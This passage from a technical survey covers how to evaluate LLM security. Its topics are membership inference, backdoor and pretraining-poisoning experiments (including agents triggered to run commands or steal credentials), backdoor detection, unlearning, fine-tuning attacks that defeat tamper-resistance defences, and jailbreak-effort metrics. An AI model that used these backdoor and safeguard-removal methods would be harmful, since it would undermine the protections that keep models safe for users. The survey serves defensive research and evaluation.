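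Authors can instead run the test on other texts that they know the model never processed, and count how often it gives a false alarm. But this measures the false alarm rate for one model across many texts, when they need the rate for one text across many models trained without it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without the text x have a low loss on it, while every model has a high loss on the other texts. The test then gives no false alarms on the other texts, but has a 50% chance of falsely accusing the developer of training on x.

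Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve this either. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and reviews, but not on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability in the text, because only the published name has spread to those other sources. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, doesn't prove that the book itself was in the training data.

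### Canaries, hold-outs and open models

A planted canary text avoids the need for counterfactual models. Before publishing a page, the author picks a string at random from a set of N equally suitable strings and hides it in the page's code, where people won't read or repeat it. Later, the author ranks all N strings by the model's loss. If the model's training data didn't include the chosen string, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and it is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance that it lands among the k lowest is therefore

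FPR ≤ k/N

If an author picks a canary at random from 1,000 strings, it has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten when the model was not trained on it. This holds for any model, because the randomness comes from the author's choice of string. The guarantee is lost if the author plants many canaries and reports only the best result.

The bound covers only false accusations. A model may retain nothing of a string it processed once, and a developer who strips hidden code from web pages will also remove the canary. Failing to detect the canary is therefore weak evidence that the page wasn't used. Canaries also can't help with anything already published, and neither can watermarking, which spreads the random signal through the text itself by favouring certain words according to a secret key. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a watermark can be detected even when only 5% of the training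 text carries it.

Randomised hold-outs suit developers who want to audit their own models. The developer removes duplicates from the whole collection, sets aside a random part and trains on the rest, which restores the conditions of the guessing game. The result shows how well an attack separates members from non-members overall, but it doesn't give the false positive rate for one disputed text. Outsiders can run the test only if the developer releases both parts.

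Open training data gives researchers the same opportunity without a developer's help. Das and colleagues recommend models trained on random samples of larger public collections, provided the tester also applies the developer's filters to the non-members. These are the best models available for comparing attacks. The results also carry over to other models to some extent. In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks on three models from other developers had AUCs within 0.04 of those on OLMo 2 models of similar size. But the three models shared much of their training data with OLMo 2, and a low false positive rate on an open model doesn't establish that the rate would be low on a commercial chatbot.

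For text that is already public, the most convincing evidence that a model was trained on it is that the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a coincidental match as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A passage of several sentences has an enormous number of plausible continuations, so a coincidence is very unlikely. But this test misses most of the texts a model was trained on. Hayes and colleagues applied it to the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

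## Testing for poisoned training data

In a poisoning test, the tester puts data into the training set and measures how it changes the model. The threat model specifies how much data the attacker can add or alter, at which stage of training, and what the attacker knows about the rest of the process. The stage matters because pre-training uses huge amounts of web text, which anyone can publish, while developers usually select the data for later stages themselves.

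To test a backdoor, the tester also chooses a trigger and the behaviour it should cause. A complete test makes four measurements:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data | Normal behaviour | Whether the trigger has an effect of its own |
| Model trained on poisoned data | Whether the backdoor stays hidden | Whether the attack works |

The attack success rate comes from the last cell, but it means little without the others, because an odd string of characters may confuse any model, and a broken model may misbehave on every input.

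All four measurements are easy with image classifiers. The attacker adds a small white square to some training pictures and labels them "cat". The tester then adds the square to new pictures of dogs and counts how many the model labels "cat".

### Attacks compared under different rules

Researchers still produced misleading results. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created four well-known attacks on image classifiers. In conditions close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time. The most successful attack, which aims to make the model misread one particular picture, fell from a 92% success rate to 51% when they trained the model with randomly cropped and flipped pictures, a standard practice, and to 7% when they mirrored the target picture. Another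 attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% on a more widely used type of network.

The original papers differed in all these conditions, and some reported as few as ten trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with common rules and published the final version in 2021. When they trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures, the four attacks succeeded about 1% to 3% of the time. A newer attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time, so the threat was real even though the earlier papers had overstated it.

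### Behaviours without a correct label

Backdoors in language models can cause open-ended behaviour that has no label, such as spreading misinformation. Rando and colleagues add that developers explicitly train models against many of these behaviours, so later training may counteract the poison.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) needed a different measure for each of four attacks. They pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then used clean data to train the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots.

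| Intended behaviour | Measure | Did it persist in the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish after a trigger | Share of responses that another model finds very improbable | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat a private prompt after a trigger | Share of the prompt that the response reproduces | Yes |
| Obey harmful requests after a trigger | Verdict of a safety classifier | Not measurably |
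| Favour a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Which of two answers the model considers more probable | Yes |

The third result depends on what is measured. The attack did not consistently increase unsafe responses, according to the classifier, but it still changed the poisoned models, which often produced incoherent text when given the trigger.

### Share of the data or number of documents

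Like most earlier researchers, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data. A 0.1% share is 100 million tokens in a training set of 100 billion, and a billion tokens in a set of a trillion. Larger training sets make poisoning harder if success depends on the share of data poisoned, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this directly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. If N is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length and D the size of the training set in tokens, then

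poisoned share = N × L / D

Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

- The 600-million-parameter model had 12 billion training tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.0035%.
- The 13-billion-parameter model had 260 billion, so the share was 0.00016%.

An attacker who needed 0.0035% of the larger set would have to insert about 5,400 documents. In the experiment, 250 were enough for both models.

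Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack didn't work with 100. They trained 72 models, three for each configuration.

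Two effects might have cancelled out here. Extra clean data could dilute the poison, while larger models could learn from fewer examples. The researchers therefore varied the amount of data separately from the model's size. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, which suggests that dilution is weak.

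The figure of 250 is much less general. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned documents could make an AI agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in five runs. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training, even with 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 and a rare string as the trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Neither the share nor the number of poisoned documents explains that pattern. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiments differed widely, so the pattern doesn't refute the 2025 result.

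In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found clearer support for counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they tried to make an agent steal credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. No backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. However, the number of clean examples varied only fourfold. The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 working backdoors also fired on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

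The experiments count poisoned documents already in the training set, but an attacker has to get them there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated doing this through comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the data filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their web text. In one test, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. Gibberish poison, the kind that needs only 250 documents, may therefore be one of the easier kinds to filter out.

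### Whether later training removes the effect

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had found that gibberish backdoors survive it, even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned. But a high success rate straight after poisoning doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, mixing poisoned and clean data in several ways. Every method produced a success rate near 100%, but the rates then fell at different speeds as clean training continued.

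Measuring early can also understate the danger. Hu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with 0.1% of the data poisoned and ordinary file paths as the trigger. The average best-of-32 rate was 30% after pre-training, 92% after the first stage of clean training, and 93% at the end, when the one-shot rate was 51%. The pre-trained models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the later training had revealed the backdoor rather than created it.

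If a backdoor disappears, the poison may have been weak. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoned documents written as example conversations, with the same trigger and the same share of the data. The final best-of-32 rate for these documents was 3%, compared with 93% for documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. The failed jailbreak backdoor in the 2024 study relied on example conversations, so its failure is poor evidence that safety training removes such backdoors in general. As with other defences, a tester has to try attacks designed to survive safety training.

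A backdoor may remain even when its success rate falls. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to respond to a trigger by producing a set phrase and then carrying out a harmful action. A tester can score the phrase and the action separately to see whether an agent still responds to the trigger after it has stopped doing harm.

### From small models to large ones

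To isolate the effect of poison, a tester should train the same model with and without it. This is impractical for leading models because each training run costs millions of dollars, and even small models are expensive to test properly. Pre-training one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 high-end graphics processors. One run per setting isn't enough, because in three runs that differed only in their random seed, their 1.7-billion-parameter models had final success rates between 24% and 84%.

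For some behaviours, testers don't need a full-size clean model. A clean model is very unlikely to produce an attacker's exact command by chance, so a few small clean models are a reasonable check. A clean model may already prefer one printer brand, but Zhang and colleagues picked the favoured product in each pair at random, so a clean model should agree with the attacker about half the time across many pairs. Clean models also sometimes give unsafe responses, and the test design doesn't set an expected rate for those.

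The larger problem is predicting what happens at sizes nobody has tested, and the trends found so far conflict:

- For the agent backdoor with file paths as the trigger, the final best-of-32 rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 93% at 4 billion.
- In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an average success rate of 26% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0% on one with 1.5 billion.
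- Graf and colleagues used poison to bias models towards one of two competing companies. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

These studies tested different behaviours over barely overlapping ranges of model size, so their findings may all be right. But they give no general rule for extending results to models many times larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers insert harmless backdoors into their real training runs and check whether the backdoors persist. This would provide evidence at full size, and developers wouldn't need a second training run if the trigger never occurs in ordinary text.

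### Scoring a detector

Someone who receives a finished model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal one. In *SilentCall*, the larger of the two poisoned agents scored about the same as the original model on average over 18 benchmarks. To evaluate a backdoor detector, testers run it on a collection of poisoned and clean models and count how many of each it flags. TrojAI, a US government research programme, produced widely used collections of such models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), still describes detection as difficult.

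In a more demanding test, the detector has to recover the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with matching clean ones. One method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

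The researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged, so that result shows only that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. A real search has to find the trigger first. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 22.5 billion possible two-token triggers, and 24,000 attempts would cover about one in a million of them. Gradient-based searches, which needed no list, never recovered the trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. False positives were also common. On one poisoned model, 97% of the random tokens caused the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's top rank was uninformative.

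A trigger doesn't have to be a word or phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model or when several fragments appear across a conversation. A scanner that tries only single tokens would miss all of these. Another kind of scanner lets the model generate text freely to see whether it reproduces poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it.

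How much a clean result should reassure us depends on two rates. If a detector flags a share d of backdoored models and a share f of clean ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose a detector flags 50% of models that have a backdoor (d) and 5% of models that don't (f), and we start with a 10% chance that a model has one. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 5.5%. If the detector can't find the kind of trigger used, d is no higher than f, and a clean result doesn't lower the chance at all. A benchmark can measure d only for the kinds of backdoor its makers thought to include.

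Monitoring an agent's actions doesn't require knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it. It caught every malicious command in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the malicious commands were all the same command in different conversations, so the result doesn't show how many other attacks the monitor would catch.

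## Testing whether knowledge has been removed

Machine unlearning began with an exact goal. If a patient asks a hospital to delete their record, the hospital should end up with a model that nobody can distinguish from one trained without that record. This is the definition in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, x the record and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

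U(A(D), x) has the same distribution as A(D without x)

The definition compares distributions because chance in training makes two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Bourtoule and colleagues met the definition by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part that contained it.

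With language models, the goal changed from removing individual records to removing knowledge of whole subjects, a change that Cooper and colleagues examined in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). Developers now want to remove everything a model has learned about bioweapons, or about the Harry Potter books. Nobody can list every document that contributed to that knowledge, so nobody knows exactly which data to leave out when training the baseline. Rando and colleagues point out that the goal also conflicts with others, since a developer may want to remove knowledge of bioweapons but keep expertise in virology, and the two overlap.

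For single facts, an exact definition is still possible. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. Imagine that the true year had been 1949 and that the training data had given that year instead. If unlearning removes the fact, this difference should leave no trace in the final weights:

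I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the trained model's weights, Y for the correct answer and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that can't be guessed from other knowledge.

### How benchmarks score forgetting

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They cover expert knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but safe enough to publish. Each question has four options, so unlearning looks complete when accuracy falls to about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Testers usually count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal can't hide it.

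To check that the model has kept its other knowledge, researchers often use MMLU, the general knowledge test mentioned earlier. But MMLU covers 57 subjects. If they were equally large and accuracy in one fell from 55% to 25%, the overall score would drop by only about half a percentage point. Unlearning could therefore destroy a model's knowledge of virology with hardly any effect on its MMLU score.

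TOFU uses invented facts so that testers can train the missing baseline, a model that never learned the material to be removed. The dataset contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, uses an unlearning method to remove some, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. A statistical test measures how closely the two models' answers about the removed authors match. A separate score measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

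MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. Four are whether the model can still reproduce the removed text, whether it can answer questions about it, whether membership inference reveals that the text was in the training data, and whether the model has kept its other knowledge. The other two concern larger removals and repeated removals. Removing a text too aggressively can also count as a failure, because if the model assigns the text an unnaturally low probability, this reveals that someone tried to remove it. Rando and colleagues cite the MUSE results as evidence that unlearning can increase privacy leaks.

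Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They made small, harmless changes to the tests, for example by linking removed and retained information in one question. Some supposedly removed facts became accessible again, and in other cases the model did much worse on knowledge it was meant to keep. They concluded that a method can fit a benchmark's particular questions without achieving what the benchmark is meant to measure.

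### Why silence is not erasure

A model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because something stops it from using the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls the second case behavioural suppression and puts most gradient-based unlearning methods in that category. Some methods leave the weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates 13 methods in AI agents, includes several that alter the input, filter the model's reasoning or adjust its internal values while it runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip these steps.

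Asking the benchmark's questions takes the least effort of any test, but it is also the easiest for a model to pass while retaining the knowledge. Rewording the questions helps, because a method may have suppressed answers to only one wording. Sampling many answers can reveal facts that the model rarely states, just as repeated attempts raise the success rate of a jailbreak. However, a tester who asks for a year 100 times may get the right one by luck, so they need to know how often a model without the knowledge would succeed.

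Other tests require the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied several of them to versions of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. Two versions had gone through unlearning, one with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal values when the input concerns a dangerous subject, and the other with NPO, which trains the model to make its original answers less likely. For comparison, the researchers trained a third version to refuse questions on the same subjects, using DPO, a standard method of safety training. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

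| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the model's inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding an optimised text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Cancelling certain directions in the internal values | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

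The retain set is material the model was supposed to keep, such as general biology. Ten texts from it can hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Recovering the answers by removing weights is similarly good evidence, because removing weights is an implausible way to teach a model anything.

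For RMU, reading the inner layers found almost nothing, although the other tests recovered most of the knowledge. Finding little in the inner layers is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. The optimised text also shows the value of adapting an attack. Earlier researchers reported that GCG, the suffix attack, didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed it to find text that keeps the model from recognising the dangerous subject, and they needed only six questions to develop it.

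RMU's designers had assumed an attacker without access to the weights, so most of these tests go beyond their claims. A high score also doesn't mean the model is useful to an attacker. With the optimised text, the RMU model chose many more correct options, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. NPO held up better than RMU in most of the tests, but its MMLU score had dropped from 58.1% to 52.1%, so part of the apparent forgetting may be general damage.

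Testing with access to a model's weights can be useful even if the developer never releases them. Che and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), studied attacks that alter a model's weights or internal values. The success of these attacks gave a cautious estimate of how well unfamiliar prompt-based attacks would work. The researchers also found that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods.

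### Recovered or newly taught?

If a tester briefly retrains a model on the removed facts, a method often called relearning, and the model then answers correctly, it may have learned the facts again. The other tests mostly avoid this problem.

*BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that had a combined score for forgetting and retention of 0.97 on one part of the TOFU benchmark, while the next best method had 0.83. The score fell after the researchers trained the model for one pass on the questions and answers it was supposed to have forgotten. That drop alone doesn't show how much knowledge BLADE had left behind, because the same training would also teach the answers to a model that had never learned them.

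One control is to give the same relearning training to a model that was never trained on the removed facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this on the TOFU benchmark. Models unlearned with its method relearned the facts more slowly than models unlearned with older methods, but still faster than the model that had never been trained on them. This last difference is better evidence of leftover knowledge than the speed of relearning alone.

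Deeb and Roger's control works without a counterfactual model. They divided a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so the retraining could restore the model's willingness to answer but couldn't teach it the missing years. Their measure is

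recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Dividing by the original model's accuracy corrects for anything the retraining teaches about answering such questions in general. For knowledge acquired in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, including RMU. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing counts towards both accuracies. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 83%.

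Deeb and Roger also checked their assumption that the facts were unrelated. They invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model, which had never processed any of them, on some of the birthdays. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, close to what guessing would achieve.

The result was different in the main experiment, where the researchers taught a model the same invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these methods seem to have removed most of what the test could detect. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pre-training, though the evidence comes from only one dataset. If they are, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more effective than it would be on real dangerous knowledge.

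A test may also find no remaining knowledge because it is too weak. Deeb and Roger checked their test on a model they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other hidden birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into unrelated facts.

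Low recovery can also mean that unlearning has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the removed subjects rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for an RMU variant. Some other versions recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that removed knowledge is often easy to recover because existing methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal values, which relearning quickly restores. It proposes changing the less prominent patterns instead and reports much better resistance to relearning, but only in its own tests.

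### Models meant to resist fine-tuning

An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't care whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or teaches it again, as long as it is cheap. Some researchers therefore try to make the fine-tuning itself fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which starts with ordinary unlearning and then trains the model against simulated attackers. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. TAR then adjusts the original weights so that such attacks will do worse. It minimises

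λ₁ × E[L_attack(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_attack is low when the attacked copy remains uncertain about the dangerous subject, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its other abilities. E averages over simulated attacks, and the λs set how much each loss counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on the MMLU subjects the model was meant to retain knowledge of.

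| Model | Subjects to keep, before attacks | WMDP biology, before attacks | WMDP biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR looks far more resistant than RMU, though it lowers performance in other subjects by nearly 13 percentage points. The paper reports that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights.

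Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then repeated the attacks. They used the models that TAR's developers had released and kept to fine-tuning, the kind of attack TAR was supposed to withstand. Small changes to the test were enough to reverse the verdict:

- Qi and colleagues ran each of three attacks from the original paper five times, with different random seeds. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had failed and one had reached about 45% accuracy. In the best of the five runs, each exceeded 60%.
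- They replaced the original training code with a widely used public library, and the attacks became more reliable.
- They raised the size of the weight updates gradually over the first 100 steps instead of 30, and reduced it gradually afterwards. The attack then succeeded consistently.
- They put the questions to an earlier version of TAR in the model's usual chat format and read the full answers. Accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning.

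The later version of TAR was no longer vulnerable to the chat format, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning on the retain set also restored much of the dangerous knowledge, so TAR had suppressed that knowledge rather than removing it.

Qi and colleagues also found why some of the original attacks had failed. The first few updates to a TAR model were enormous and seemed to damage it before it could learn anything. Starting with smaller updates avoided this. An attacker who looked at a graph of the training error would probably notice the problem and try the same fix, which is standard practice.

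They ran the same kind of check on RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning, which is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. The original code always presented the training data in the same order. Shuffling the data and repeating the attack five times broke the defence in several cases, as did fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

### Why so many settings weaken a negative result

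Someone who attacks an image classifier changes only the picture, but someone who fine-tunes a model has to choose the data, the size of the updates, how that size changes during training, the number of steps, the optimisation algorithm and which weights to train. Five options for each of these six choices would give 15,625 combinations, and each combination can give different results when repeated.

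Suppose a tester picks 28 combinations at random and none works. At 95% confidence, as many as 10% of all combinations could still work. If 10% did, an attacker trying combinations at random would need about ten attempts on average. In practice the tester's choices aren't random. Qi and colleagues counted 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper they examined, and 20 of these were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset.

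Averaging over the attacks hides the problem further. Only two of the 28 attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and those two largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 26% and two raise it to 60%, the average is about 28%, but an attacker would use one of the two. Qi and colleagues recommend emphasising the worst case. They also suggest making narrower claims, similar to the ratings for safes. A safe's rating may certify that an expert with common tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version claims resistance to hundreds.

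Software can search the settings more thoroughly. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complied with every request but could no longer help. In one search without the limit, a model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

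Every model had at least one attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3 8B with TAR scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but before any attack it scored only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The benchmark measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so these results are weak evidence about whether their knowledge could be removed. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster may therefore be useful against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, even though it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

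Even a complete search of fine-tuning settings would leave out attacks that involve no training. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested two such attacks on defences built to survive fine-tuning, and success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that an open-weight model needs more than resistance to fine-tuning, because its users can also manipulate its internal values directly.

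### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less to remove later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) did this for knowledge related to biological threats and reported that its models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. This resistance is much stronger than the results for unlearning. A plausible reason is that an attacker can't restore knowledge the model never had and has to teach it instead.

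Filtering requires training a new model, can miss relevant documents, and doesn't stop an attacker from supplying the missing information in a prompt. The 10,000-step figure comes from the method's developers. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers find resistance to only several hundred.

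Filtered models could also help supply the missing baseline for whole subjects. A tester can train a filtered model and an unlearned model on the same dangerous texts. The filtered model learns at roughly the speed of a model meeting the subject for the first time, so an unlearned model that learns much faster probably still had some of the knowledge. The comparison is approximate because the filter may have missed some documents or removed useful background knowledge as well.

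The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of security, since a step may cost very little. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. The models were small, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of breaking such safeguards grows with model size. *TamperTest* proposes measuring a model's safety and capabilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after it. That would show how much an attacker gains at each stage, and a tester could convert the steps into a dollar cost.

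Few developers have published such measurements. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper and colleagues write that OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

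## Measuring the defences of deployed products

Most people use a language model through a product, such as a chatbot, that adds other defences to the trained model. Filters check requests and answers, and the company monitors accounts for suspicious patterns of activity and can ban users. Outsiders see only the final answers, so when an attack fails, they usually can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the answer or the company had already fixed the weakness. Sometimes a different model answers. When the filters around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a risky request, the product passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

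The best-defended products block nearly every individual attempt, so their attack success rates (ASRs) are all close to zero and are a poor measure of how hard the products are to break. Testers therefore measure how much effort a successful attack takes, in hours, money or number of attempts.

### Hours to the first success

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for harmful questions about biology. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours for the second and had to develop a new attack.

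Such a test estimates how quickly people with a certain skill find a working attack. If they find them at a steady rate of λ per hour, then

P(no success after t hours) = e^(−λt)

and the average time to the first success is 1/λ. Individual searches vary widely around this average. If it is 7 hours, one search in ten will succeed within 45 minutes and one in twenty will take more than 21 hours. Suppose AISI's two systems were in fact equally hard to break. By this formula, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 43. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain.

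The time also depends on who is searching. An expert who hadn't heard of the public weakness would have needed longer than 10 minutes, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop the second attack.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and progress was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that finding one took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness, and AISI attributes most of the differences to how much developers invest in defences.

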